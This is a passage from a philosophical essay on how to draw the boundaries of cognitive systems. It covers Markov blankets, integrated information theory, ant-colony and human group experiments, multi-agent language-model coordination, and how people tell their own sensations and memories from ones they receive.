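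Gillett and colleagues say that nobody has to define the boundary beforehand because investigation sets it. Investigation does determine what belongs to the system between the input and the output, but the investigator still has to choose these endpoints. The revised test is therefore similar to Davies and Michaelian's procedure, which starts from a task. For the three programs, both methods pick out ABC when the endpoints are a user's question and its answer, and B alone when they are a web page and its summary.

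The experimental version improves on tracing information by excluding the dead author of a web page, whom Davies and Michaelian's procedure seemed to include. The author fails the top-down condition because a question asked today cannot affect what the author wrote. But the text of the page fails it too, since the question affects only whether a program retrieves the text. We have to either leave the stored text out of the system or treat its retrieval as the component.

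### What a Markov blanket separates

A statistical method might avoid having to choose an activity. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes what lies inside it statistically independent of what lies outside. If i stands for the inside, e for the outside and b for the blanket, then

p(i, e | b) = p(i | b) p(e | b).

Once we know b, learning i does not help us predict e. For example, the temperature of a room may affect a person only through the skin. If we knew everything relevant about the skin, the room's temperature would not help us predict what happened inside the body.

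The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the idea for causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to their effects without forming loops. In such a graph, the blanket of a variable consists of:

- its parents, which directly affect it;
- its children, which it directly affects;
- its children's other parents.

Suppose that A, B and C are now the outputs of the three programs, so that the graph is A → B → C. The probability of a particular page, summary and answer is

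p(a, b, c) = p(a) p(b | a) p(c | b).

Dividing by p(b) gives p(a, c | b) = p(a | b) p(c | b), so B screens off A from C. Once we know the summary, also knowing the page doesn't help us predict the answer.

This does not make B the boundary of anything in particular. We get a different blanket depending on what we put inside.

| Inside | Blanket | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | C |
| B | A and C | nothing |
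| C | B | A |
| A and B | C | nothing |
| B and C | A | nothing |
| A and C | B | nothing |

A and C can each be inside the blanket, outside it or part of it, while B can only be inside it or part of it. Even the grouping AC has a blanket, although it didn't qualify as a system under any task we considered. We can calculate the blanket exactly once we have chosen what is inside, but the calculation doesn't justify that choice.

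The rule about other parents shows why a blanket need not resemble a skin. Suppose the user's question also affects C's answer, and C replies "I don't know" whenever the summary is irrelevant. If we see that reply and learn that the question was about rain, we can infer that B's summary did not cover rain. The question therefore belongs to B's blanket, although it never reaches B.

In *How to determine the boundaries of the mind*, Kirchhoff and Kiverstein use Markov blankets to decide where a mind ends. They build on the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. In his account, a blanket consists of sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein hold that blankets can be nested, with cells inside organs and organs inside organisms, and that the boundary of a mind can sometimes include things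 in the environment. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy has used the same mathematics to argue that the mind is confined within the nervous system. Since both sides can find a blanket that fits their view, finding one cannot settle their disagreement.

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish "Pearl blankets", which belong to a researcher's model and show which variables the researcher can ignore, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries between physical systems and their environments. They argue that the mathematics of Pearl blankets does not establish Friston blankets. Finding the boundary of a mind with a Markov blanket requires further premises about the world and about how the model relates to it.

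Kirchhoff and Kiverstein further assume that the relevant systems act to keep themselves in the states they need to survive. This excludes many of the blankets that one could draw around arbitrary collections of variables. But several boundaries remain, because a body maintains itself and so does each of its cells. The assumption also does more than the blanket to identify the system. If we can already tell which system maintains itself, the blanket describes how that system is connected to its surroundings.

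### Comparing a whole with its parts

Integrated information theory, proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, comes closer to finding a boundary without being told where to look. It is a theory of consciousness, and by "integrated information" it means, roughly, how much a system's parts determine about its past and future together that they do not determine separately. The calculation goes as follows in outline:

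1. List the units, their possible states and the probability of each next state given the present one.
2. Choose some of the units as a candidate system and measure how far its present state constrains its own past and next states.
3. Divide the candidate into parts, replace the influence between them with random noise and measure again.
4. Repeat this for every division. The division that makes the least difference gives the candidate's integrated information, written φ.
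5. Compare all the candidates that overlap, and keep only the one with the highest φ.

Tononi calls the principle behind the last step "exclusion". It also applies to scale, so the calculation has to compare descriptions that use larger and smaller units and longer and shorter time intervals.

We can illustrate the comparison with a much simpler measure than the current theory's. Imagine a group with two members, each consisting of a left lamp and a right lamp that can be on or off. At every step, each left lamp copies its own member's right lamp. Each right lamp copies its own member's left lamp with probability 1 − p, and the other member's left lamp with probability p. The higher p is, the more closely the members are connected.

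Assume that all present states are equally likely. For each lamp in a system, take the number of bits that the system's present state gives about that lamp's next state, and let I be the sum of these numbers. For a division into parts X and Y,

φ = I(whole) − I(X) − I(Y),

using the division that makes this difference smallest.

Suppose first that p = 0.1. A member's right lamp determines its next left lamp, which gives 1 bit. Its left lamp predicts its next right lamp 95% of the time, because the right lamp copies it 90% of the time and matches it by chance half of the remaining time. That gives another 0.71 bits. Neither lamp's state helps predict its own next state, so dividing the member loses all 1.71 bits. The whole group carries 3.53 bits and the two members separately carry a total of 3.43 bits, so dividing the group into its members loses only 0.10 bits.

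| Chance of copying the other member (p) | φ of each member | φ of the group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.71 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 | 1.03 | 1.22 |

The values are equal when p is about 0.73. Exclusion leaves two systems below that point and one above it. The rule so avoids the unclear cases that Schwitzgebel and Nelson expect when someone joins minds gradually, though an exact tie would need a further rule.

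When p is 0.8, the measurements are also consistent with there being three integrated systems, two of them inside the third. The answer is unique because exclusion allows only one system among overlapping candidates. Tononi bases exclusion on the claim that every experience is definite, containing what it does and nothing more. Someone who accepts that claim about experience may still hold that cognitive systems, or computing systems of the kind Hutchins describes, can overlap.

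For the three programs, the theory gives no useful boundary. It requires the parts of a system to affect one another in both directions, but here the effects run only from A to B and from B to C. If we treat the programs as three units, every grouping of two or more has a φ of zero. The theory therefore gives no basis for classifying the web page as internal to any of these groupings, although an engineer may need to study AB or ABC.

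### List's argument about groups

In *What Is It Like to Be a Group Agent?* (2018), the philosopher Christian List accepts that groups such as companies, courts and states can be agents, but uses integrated information theory to argue tentatively that group agents are not conscious. The people in a group exchange relatively little information, while the parts of each person's brain are closely connected. If the brains therefore have higher φ than the group, exclusion implies that the members are conscious and the group is not.

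List reaches the same conclusion as Harnad for a different reason. Harnad sees no sign that groups feel anything, whereas List relies on a theory that implies they do not. List's argument also allows the group to remain an agent. A message between two directors could be internal to the company as an agent even though it passes between two conscious systems.

Schwitzgebel objects that, under exclusion, people could lose consciousness because the group around them became slightly more integrated. In the lamp example, increasing p from 0.72 to 0.74 would mean that each member no longer existed as a separate system, though its lamps would behave almost as before. Block raised a similar objection to Putnam's rule against conscious parts. List can reply that actual companies are far from that point. This protects the conclusion about companies, but the exclusion premise still has a consequence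 that many people would consider absurd.

The comparison between brains and groups is also an estimate, since nobody can calculate φ for either. A set of n units can be divided into two parts in 2^(n−1) − 1 ways, which is about 4 × 10^90 for the 302 neurons of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. Slow communication makes it plausible that groups have low φ, but φ depends on the pattern of influence as well as its quantity. Erik Hoel and colleagues have shown that a system can have higher φ when it is described in larger units, so List's argument requires that the group falls short at every scale, including one where the units are whole people.

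Others reject the theory itself. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that some simple, regular networks could have very high φ without doing anything that looks intelligent, and Tononi accepted that the theory would count them as conscious. Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued in 2019 that, for any network with feedback, there is one without feedback that produces the same outputs from the same inputs. The network without feedback has a φ of zero, so the theory would assign different consciousness to systems that no behavioural experiment could tell apart. Defenders can answer that consciousness depends on a system's causal structure, not its behaviour. Still, an argument about groups that relies on this theory depends on a premise that is very much in dispute.

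### Boundaries derived from dynamics

Some recent work tries to find agents in the way a system changes over time, but much of it assumes the boundary from the start. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) begins with an interface, made up of a set of actions and a set of observations, through which an agent and its environment exchange signals. It defines an agent as a rule that gives the probability of each action after a given history, and an environment as a similar rule for observations. Swapping the two sets turns every agent into an environment and vice versa, so these definitions don't determine which side of the interface is the agent.

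For program B, the pages it receives are observations and its summaries are actions, but these roles are reversed from the other side. The choice of boundary still matters, because Abel and colleagues point to earlier work showing that moving the boundary can change which policy is best for a learning agent.

*Viability Space Decomposition* (2026), which studies when agents survive, describes agents and their environment as systems that receive changing inputs from one another but together form a whole that needs no further input. One could in principle divide this whole in any way, and the paper explicitly starts by dividing it into individual agents and a shared environment. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) likewise treats the boundary, the scale of observation and the period over which an experimenter looks for effects as parts of the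 experiment's design. Random interventions can then show how much each side affects the other, but they cannot show that the investigator drew the boundary in the right place.

Other methods do search for the boundary. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) labels each small element of a system as part of an object, its boundary or its surroundings, and lets the labels change over time. An exhaustive search for blankets is impractical because the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. The paper therefore assumes that a few hidden variables drive the many measured ones and already form a blanket.

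A Markov blanket model can locate an object without anyone marking its outline beforehand. But finding a blanket this way is not evidence that the system has one, because the blanket is built into the model. It would be better evidence if the model predicted the system's behaviour more accurately than a model without blankets. That result would still depend on what the researchers measured. For example, a silent video of two pilots records their movements but not the speech they use to coordinate.

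Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, treats the choice of boundary as an optimisation problem. He starts with an agent state X, an environment state E and a port through which each affects the other. If Π_E(E_t) is what the environment makes available at the port at time t, then

X_{t+1} ⊥ E_t | (X_t, Π_E(E_t)).

This means that, once we know the agent's present state and what is at the ports, the rest of the environment gives no further information about the agent's next state. A similar condition applies in the other direction, so the ports form a Markov blanket. This alone does not restrict the boundary much, because if the ports can carry the environment's whole state, the condition holds wherever we divide the system.

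Fagan therefore adds two measures of efficiency. The first, which he calls intelligence, is the amount of goal-directed work a system produces per unit of information it processes irreversibly, erasing distinctions it cannot recover. The second is the amount of work the system supports per unit of information it preserves. He defines the agent's boundary as the smallest one that maximises these efficiencies.

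Unlike the blanket, this gives a reason for preferring one boundary to another. But the calculation needs a goal, a period and a scale of description, and Fagan says the measures are relative to scale and boundary. If the goal is to fetch pages, the best boundary might enclose A alone, but if the goal is to give correct answers, it might have to enclose ABC. The two efficiencies could also be greatest at different boundaries, and then we would have to decide which matters more.

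*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) questions whether to divide a body from its environment at all. It treats the two as one continuous physical system and looks for an agent's own rules at a higher level, where the states are discrete. The important boundary is then between levels of description. A spoken warning and the vibration it causes in a listener's ear would both be on the lower level, although only the vibration is inside the listener's body. This account depends on the assumption that the higher level has its own dynamics, and it does not by itself determine whether the higher-level states belong to one pilot or to the crew.

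According to *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), some existing measures detect when a whole has properties beyond those of its parts but give no criterion for when it is a collective agent. Theories of coalitions in games predict which members will join forces and what they can achieve together, but they do not address whether the coalition is itself an agent.

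## Whether groups do cognitive work that their members do not

Experiments on groups also depend on a choice made beforehand, the choice of a task. But once someone has chosen the task, we can compare the group's performance with what its members do alone, and find out whether we would miss anything by studying only the members. An experiment gives good grounds for explaining a performance at the level of the group if it meets three conditions:

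- The group succeeds where its members fail when they work alone.
- The difference depends on how the members interact.
- Someone who knew only how the members behave alone would not have predicted it.

The last condition has to be about members studied alone. Someone who knew every member and every interaction could in principle predict everything the group does, so no group would qualify if its behavior had to be unpredictable even from that knowledge.

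Groups can easily seem to meet the first condition when they don't. If each of five animals has a 20% chance of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least one solves it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, even if the five never meet. *Problem-solving in groups of common marmosets (Callithrix jacchus)* accounts for this by comparing real groups of these small monkeys with "virtual" groups, made by pooling the scores of animals tested alone. The real groups were more likely to solve the problems and solved them faster. The marmosets persevered more in company, especially after one of them had solved a complex task.

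This is an effect of the group, and we could not have found it by testing marmosets individually. But each monkey may still have worked out its own solution and just tried for longer in the group. A group can improve its members' thinking without that thinking being distributed among them, so we also need to know how the group gets its result.

### Ants choosing a nest

*Temnothorax rugatulus* ants live in rock crevices, in colonies of a few hundred workers. When a colony needs a new home, scouts inspect possible sites. A scout that finds a good one returns and leads a nestmate to it, and the nestmate may then do the same. Better sites attract recruits faster. Once enough ants have gathered at a site, the workers start carrying the rest of the colony there.

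Sasaki and Pratt (2012), in *Groups have a larger cognitive capacity than individuals*, compared whole colonies with ants choosing alone. They chose either between one good and one poor nest, or among four good and four poor ones. Lone ants did well with two nests. With eight, according to Science News, they chose a good one only 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. Inside Science's *When Ants Get Together to Make a Decision* (2012) reports that colonies chose a good nest 90% of the time in both cases.

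Pooling the choices of lone ants would not produce this result, because if 101 ants each had a 50% chance of choosing a good nest, a majority vote would also be right 50% of the time. Sasaki and Pratt attribute the colonies' advantage to a change in what each ant does. An ant in a colony visits only one or two sites, whereas a lone ant has to visit many more to cover the same options and seems to become overloaded.

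The ants in a colony do have an easier job, but that is because the colony divides the job up and combines the results, and no single ant does either. ASU News' *New research shows ants share decision-making to lessen 'information overload'* mentions earlier research in which a colony compared two sites although no ant had visited both. Blomberg was looking for a computation with representations that are not representations for any one member, and the colony is a better example of this than Hutchins's navigation team. The relative numbers of ants at the two sites reflect which site is better, but no ant needs to know both numbers.

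Ant colonies do not always choose better than lone ants. *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult* (Sasaki, Granovskiy and Mann, 2013) describes an experiment in which ants chose between two nests. One nest was always dark, which these ants prefer, and the experimenters varied the brightness of the other. Colonies were more accurate when the nests were nearly alike, but lone ants were more accurate when the nests were very different. On the easiest choices, lone ants picked the darker nest 90% of the time and colonies 80%, according to *Madness of Crowds* (Yong, 2013).

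The same process explains both results. Recruits bring further recruits, which amplifies a small difference between two similar nests. But if many ants find the bad nest early, they can reach the required number before other ants have recruited support for the good one. The ants at the bad nest do not know that a better one exists, whereas a lone ant visits both and easily sees the difference.

On these easy choices, a majority vote among three independent lone ants would be right 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or about 97%, of the time. The colony has hundreds of ants but is right only 80% of the time. This is good evidence that a colony is more than a collection of separate judges, even though interaction makes it less accurate here. The first condition is therefore too narrow, because a group that fails where its members succeed also needs a group-level explanation.

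### How long a choice takes

Colonies and lone ants also differ in speed. In *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018) tested two models of decision-making developed for individual vertebrates. In the Tug of War model, the animal compares the options with each other, which takes time, so choosing between two options should take longer than accepting a single one. In the Sequential Choice Model, the animal evaluates each option separately and takes the first to reach a threshold. Choosing should then be faster with two options than with one, just as a passenger who can take either of two buses waits less on average than one who needs a particular bus.

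Some invented numbers show what else this second model predicts. Suppose that accepting a good nest takes 60 or 100 minutes, with equal chances, and accepting a poor one takes 80 or 120. The averages are 80 and 100 minutes when only one nest is available. When both are available, there are four equally likely cases:

| Good nest would take | Poor nest would take | Choice | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
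| 60 | 80 | good | 60 |
| 60 | 120 | good | 60 |
| 100 | 80 | poor | 80 |
| 100 | 120 | good | 100 |

The average is now 75 minutes. Choices of the good nest take 73 minutes on average, only 7 fewer than before. Choices of the poor nest take 20 minutes less than before, because it is chosen only when the choice is quick.

Colonies fitted this model fairly well. They decided faster with two nests than with one, though the difference was clear only when they chose the poor nest. Lone ants took longer with two nests, as the Tug of War model predicts. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* cites another such reversal, in which lone ants take longer to choose between two similar nests than between two different ones, while colonies take less time.

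So a model of how one ant decides would give the wrong answer about a colony, which is a good reason to treat the colony as a unit of analysis. But it gives us little reason to think the colony has a mind, because the model that fits the colony also fits the passenger's two buses.

The comparison has limits, because worker ants rarely decide alone in nature, and Sasaki and colleagues warn against reading too much into the decisions of isolated ones. *Collective versus individual cognition in decision-making by ant colonies* also found that single workers can make the decisions a colony normally makes if they have timely access to all the options. It concludes that collective decision-making lets the ants solve larger problems but need not give a colony wholly new abilities. The colony does work that no member does, but a member could do much of it on a smaller scale.

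### Ants and people moving a T

Tasks that both a group and a single member can attempt are hard to find. *The 2025 motile active matter roadmap* recommends puzzles that work at both scales, such as carrying an object through a narrow space. In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) gave ants and people the same puzzle at different sizes. The participants had to move a large T-shaped object through three chambers connected by two narrow slits. The obvious moves fail because the T fits through only after an indirect series of turns.

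The ants were longhorn crazy ants, which took the T for food and tried to bring it to their nest. They worked alone, in groups of about seven or in groups of about 80. People worked alone, in groups of six to nine or in groups of 26, as Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024) explains. Some groups of people could talk. Others could not speak or gesture, and wore masks and sunglasses, so they could communicate only by pulling on the handles, much as ants do. Giancotti, in *My Notes on*, gives approximate rates of success:

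| Who moved the T | How often they succeeded |
|---|---|
| One ant | very rarely |
| About 7 ants | about half the time |
| About 80 ants | always, given enough attempts |
| One person | about 60% in under 13 attempts |
| A group of people who could not talk | about 17% in under 13 attempts |
| A group of people who could talk | about 75% in under 13 attempts |

(The measures for ants and people differ, so the table does not show that 80 ants did better than a person. People did better on average, though the best groups of ants outperformed the worst groups of people.)

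Dreyer and colleagues explain the ants' improvement with a simulation in which each ant follows a simple rule. An ant that has just taken hold of the T pulls towards the nest. After about ten seconds, it pulls in whatever direction the T is moving where the ant is holding it. In a large group, one newcomer makes little difference, so the T keeps moving in the same direction and slides along a wall until it reaches an opening. Small groups change direction too often and get stuck in dead ends.

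Dreyer and colleagues call this persistence a short-term memory, which the group holds in the alignment of its members' pulls. If we accept this description, the group stores the direction of travel as a datum. An ant can feel which way the T is moving now but doesn't have to remember which way it moved before. The direction could also stay the same while the ants were replaced one at a time, as long as each newcomer had time to align its pull with the others'. The memory therefore belongs to the group in a stronger sense than the speeds in a cockpit do, since a pilot can read those from a card.

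The group's memory holds only one direction for a short time, and a crowd leaving a stadium has something similar. It still counts as memory because the past direction affects what the ants do next and helps them get through the maze, but this does not imply that the group recalls anything.

Groups of people working without talking did much worse than individuals. Sensors in the handles showed that a few people pulled first, the T went roughly where most of them wanted, and everyone else quickly joined in. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that people gave up their own opinions for whatever they expected the others to choose, which was usually the most obvious move and usually wrong. We could not have predicted the fall from 60% to 17% by testing people one at a time.

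Even the groups that talked did less well than they could have. If 60% of people can solve the puzzle in under 13 attempts, the chance that a group of six includes at least one such person is 1 − 0.4⁶, or more than 99%. A group that always followed its best member would therefore nearly always succeed, but these groups succeeded about 75% of the time. The Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* reports that groups that could talk performed about as well as their average member rather than their best. They could discuss less obvious moves before pulling, but they were apparently not good at recognising who was right.

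### A general factor in human groups

Psychologists have also asked whether some groups do better than others at many different tasks, and whether the members' own intelligence predicts this. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues gave groups a variety of tasks and looked for a single factor behind their scores. They copied the method psychologists use to measure general intelligence in individuals, where people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

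*A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* summarizes the results of Woolley and colleagues, who studied 192 groups of three to five people. One factor, which they called collective intelligence, accounted for 43–44% of the variation in performance across the tasks. Its correlation with the members' average intelligence was only 0.15, so that average accounted for about 2% of the variation in the factor. Groups scored higher on the factor when their members took more equal turns in conversation and were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. The factor also predicted performance on a further task, with a correlation of 0.52 for a computer game of checkers and 0.28 for an architectural design.

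If these results hold, they satisfy the second and third conditions fairly well, because equal turn-taking is a feature of the conversation and testing people separately would reveal little about it. They do not show whether the first condition is met, because one group can be consistently better than another even if both do worse than their best members would alone.

Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined the data and found that they did not support a single general factor. Credé told the World Economic Forum that a group's performance depends on several things, including leadership, communication and decision-making skill. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, continued to defend the factor against the criticism.

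Later work gives the factor a weaker role. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, combined eight samples totalling 857 groups and found a correlation of 0.26 between the factor and performance on other tasks, so the factor explained about 7% of the variation. Studies covering more than half of these groups had not controlled for the members' own intelligence. This matters because, as *High-performing teams* notes, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta had found that members' average IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups. If they are right, collective intelligence mostly reflects the intelligence of individual members.

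The ant experiments and the finding that silent groups of people do badly at the puzzle each concern a single task, so this dispute does not count against them. A group could have an advantage at choosing nests or catching mistakes in navigation without having a general ability that appears in everything it does.

### Agents made from language models

A language model takes in text and produces text. To make an agent from one, a programmer adds ordinary code that determines what text to send to the model and what to do with its output. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the harness, and defines an agentic language model as the model plus its harness. The harness might run a search specified in the model's output, add the results to the next input, and repeat this until the task is finished. It can also save notes and supply them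 to the model later.

Several such agents can work together by sending each other messages or by sharing a store, such as a file they can all read and change. Suppose one agent writes "the supplier's prices are out of date" in the file, and another reads it an hour later. The note leaves the system and comes back in if the system is only the two agents, but it is internal the whole time if the system includes the file.

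Engineers often assign these labels according to who controls the store. Wu and Or (2025), in *Towards Open Complex Human—AI Agents Collaboration System for Problem-Solving and Knowledge Management*, call a public database external, and a copy that an agent controls internal. The two may contain exactly the same text, but the distinction is useful, because strangers can change the public database at any time and the agent has to allow for that. It works less well for a file shared by two agents, since each controls the file but neither can be sure what the other will do to it. (Whether a model can recognise which of the notes it wrote itself is a separate question.)

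Van Duijn and colleagues ask whether the unit of analysis should be the model, the system or the environment. The cooperative card game Hanabi illustrates what this choice involves. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they can see everyone's cards except their own. They must play the cards in the right order, and can tell each other about the cards only through a limited number of hints about colour or number.

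Suppose three language-model agents are playing a card game, and one tells another that its second card is red. The receiving agent's harness saves the hint and includes it in the text the agent gets on every later turn.

| Unit | The new hint is | The saved hint, on a later turn, is |
|---|---|---|
| The receiving model | an input | an input |
| The receiving model and its harness | an input | internal |
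| All three agents | internal | internal |

If the agent later plays the card wrongly, the unit we should study depends on what went wrong. If the harness lost the hint, testing the model by itself would not reveal the fault. The model may instead have received the hint and misinterpreted it. Or the hint may have been useless because the other agent relied on its partner to infer more from it, in which case we have to study at least two agents together to find the mistake.

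Hanabi also separates where a datum is from who has access to it. The red card is in one player's hand, yet that player is the only one who cannot see it. The team has all the information about the cards its players hold, although no single player does. That isn't enough for the team to play well, because someone still has to give the right hint.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether groups of language-model agents have a structure of their own or are only collections of individuals. Each agent guesses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group succeeds if the guesses add up to a hidden number. The agents cannot communicate and do not know the size of the group or each other's guesses. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

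The game is difficult because the agents have to behave differently from one another. Suppose the hidden number is 173 and all ten agents repeatedly guess the midpoint of the remaining range. They guess 25, 12, 18, 15, 16 and 17, for totals of 250, 120, 180, 150, 160 and 170. They cannot reach 173 while they all guess the same number, because 17 each is too low and 18 each is too high. They would reach it if three of them guessed 18 and the other seven guessed 17.

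Riedl ran 200 groups of ten agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, under each of three sets of instructions. The plain instructions explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint. The second set also gave each agent a persona, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third set included personas and told agents to consider what others might guess and adjust their own guesses to complement the group.

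Riedl then looked for synergy, which is information that several agents' guesses carry jointly but not separately. If you toss two coins, neither coin by itself tells you anything about whether they match, but the two together settle the question. One of Riedl's measures compares how well the whole group's error predicts its next error with how well each agent's guess predicts it:

S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) − Σ_k I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})

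Here V_t is the group's error in round t, X_{k,t} is how far agent k's guess is from an equal share of the hidden number, and I(X; Y) is the number of bits that knowing X gives about Y. Suppose there are two agents and the group's state stays the same from one round to the next. If the state is whether their guesses match, and each guess alone is random, then S = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. If the agents always guess alike and the state is that guess, each agent's guess predicts the next state perfectly, and S = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. A positive value therefore indicates synergy, but a negative one does not rule it out, because agents that duplicate each other's information lower the score.

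A second measure splits the information that two agents' guesses give about the pair's next guesses into four parts: information available only from the first agent, only from the second, from either one alone, and only from both together. The last part is the synergy. A third measure tests how well three agents' guesses together predict the group's next error, and whether all three predict it better than the best two of them.

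| | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Do three agents jointly predict the next error? | no | no | yes |
| Do three predict it better than the best two? | slightly | no | no |
| Lasting differences between agents | fewest groups | more groups | most groups |

By the first measure, synergy was above zero under all three sets of instructions. But only about 3.5% of individual groups had a significant result, fewer than the 5% we would expect by chance. The evidence comes from combining hundreds of groups, so it is hard to say that any particular group was integrated.

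Riedl concludes that the third set of instructions turned collections of agents into coordinated groups. The second and fourth rows of the table support this, but the first row seems to contradict it. Riedl also repeated the pairwise test with guesses sorted into three levels rather than two. After correcting for gradual changes over time, Riedl found synergy under the first two sets of instructions but not the third. In a comparison with simulated agents that each follow the feedback independently, synergy appeared only under the third. Riedl considers the second comparison stricter, and it does come closer to testing whether the agents complement each other. But the result reverses with the method of correction, so it is weak support for a firm conclusion.

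The groups under the third set of instructions were not significantly more successful. Neither synergy nor duplicated information predicted success by itself, but groups with both did better. A plausible explanation is that agents have to agree about which way to move while also making different guesses. Results were similar with three other capable models, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to stop oscillating between too high and too low. (Much more capable models are now available, and they may play the game differently.)

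The experiment does not meet the first condition, and Riedl does not claim that it does. The game is hard only because a group plays it; a single agent choosing the total, from 0 to 500, could find the number in at most nine guesses by always trying the midpoint of the remaining range. The experiment is better evidence for the second condition, since identical models with different instructions produced different patterns across the group. But in the third set of instructions, the programmer told each agent to complement the others, so some of the coordination came from the programmer.

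### Where the group in the game ends

Riedl warns that synergy does not imply sophisticated cognition or consciousness, since it also appears in simple systems, such as the spread of a contagion. The ant experiments support the same caution. A few rules about recruiting and pulling are enough to explain how a colony chooses a nest or moves a T-shaped object, without assuming that the colony feels or believes anything. Rupert's argument from simplicity would rule out adding a colony's mind to the ants and their interactions, but it does not justify omitting the interactions from the explanation.

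In these experiments, the system's boundary depends on what we are trying to explain. The ants moving the T affect each other through it, so an explanation of how they keep to one direction has to include the T. If we are explaining how long a newly attached ant keeps pulling towards the nest, we treat the T and the other ants as part of that ant's surroundings.

In the guessing game, the ten agents send their guesses only to a program, which adds them up and reports whether the total is too high or too low. If the system is the ten agents alone, every guess is an output, every report is an input, and no data passes between members. If the system includes the program, the guesses and reports are all internal. Riedl's measures detect patterns among the agents' guesses in either case, so we can't use them to decide whether the program is part of the group.

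We may have reason to include the program in the system or leave it out, depending on what we want to explain. Suppose the program reported how far the total was from the hidden number, instead of only whether it was too high or too low. The group would probably succeed more often, even with the same agents and instructions. Someone explaining the group's success would therefore need to include the program in the system, while someone explaining why one agent guessed 18 could treat the program's report as input.

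## How a system tells its own data from data it receives

In Riedl's guessing game, the investigator decides whether the program that adds up the guesses belongs to the group. But many systems themselves distinguish their own data from data that comes from elsewhere. People usually know whether they moved their own arm or someone else moved it, and whether they saw an accident or only heard about it. Perhaps the boundary of such a system lies wherever the system puts it, regardless of what an investigator wants to know.

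To tell its own data from data it receives, a system needs some feature of a datum to depend on where the datum came from and to affect what the system does with it. We can call this feature the datum's mark. It may be an explicit label, such as the sender's address on a letter, or only a difference in how strong or familiar the datum seems.

### Pressing on one's own finger

When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it keeps a copy and uses it to predict what the movement will feel like. It then weakens the sensations it predicted, which helps explain why people can't tickle themselves. *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability* (Valè, Tomić and colleagues, 2025) measured this weakening with a matching task. A motor pressed a lever onto a participant's left index finger, and the participant then tried to reproduce the force, by pressing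 with their right index finger in one condition and by moving a slider that controlled the motor in the other.

People pressed too hard with their own finger because the force felt weaker than it was. In one dataset of 117 people, after exclusions, they produced about 1.61 times as much force with the finger as with the slider. A force they applied directly therefore felt about 62% (1/1.61) as strong as the same force applied through the slider.

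The participant causes the force in both conditions, so the mechanism is already making a mistake in the slider condition. The brain weakens a sensation when it can predict it from the movement, and it has had little practice predicting what a slider will do. The weakening can also be too small. Valè and colleagues estimate it at 27% for people with schizophrenia and 41% for a comparison group, though the groups were small and the interval for the difference only just excludes zero.

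People can make the opposite mistake with rubber hands. If an experimenter strokes a visible rubber hand and the participant's hidden real hand at the same time, many people start to feel that the rubber hand is theirs. Medical Xpress' *Experiments suggest body ownership causes weakening of self-generated tactile sensations* (2017) reports that when such a hand pressed on the participant's real finger, the touch felt weaker, as a self-applied touch does, but only if the rubber hand felt like the participant's own. In *That's my hand therefore that's my willed action* (2017), a fake hand pressed a button that gave the participant a mild electrical stimulus. Participants who felt that the hand was theirs also felt that they had willed the movement.

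It would be odd to conclude that the rubber hand had become part of the participant, but an artificial limb is a less clear case. *Measuring embodiment*, a review of research on prostheses, reports that when amputees touched their own foot with a prosthesis, the touch felt weaker than one from another person. Many people would agree that the prosthesis is part of its user's body, but probably because the user walks or grips with it every day. The rubber hand produces much the same weakening after a short laboratory session.

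### Where a memory came from

Memories also have to be sorted by source. According to the source monitoring account, developed by the psychologist Marcia Johnson and colleagues, a memory usually has no label showing whether the person saw, imagined or heard about the event. People work this out from the memory's contents when the question comes up. For example, a lot of visual detail suggests that they saw the event, while remembering the effort of making it up suggests that they imagined it. Aleph's difficulty in telling which robot or record supplied a memory is therefore a more extreme version of an ordinary human one.

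People can mistake an event suggested to them for one they remember, as Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell showed in 1995. They gave 24 people short accounts of four childhood events. Relatives had supplied three of them, and the fourth, about getting lost in a shopping mall, was invented. Seven people (29%) at first said they remembered the invented event at least partly, and six still did in later interviews. They described it in fewer words than the real events and rated it as less clear, so the contents of the memory carried some information about its source, but not enough for everyone to recognize it as invented.

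People also make the reverse mistake and take someone else's idea for their own. Dror and Harnad say that retrieving a word from memory may feel much like retrieving it from a search engine. A month later, a person may not remember which they did. If marking determined the boundary, a fact from the web would become internal to the person once they forgot looking it up.

### A shake of the head

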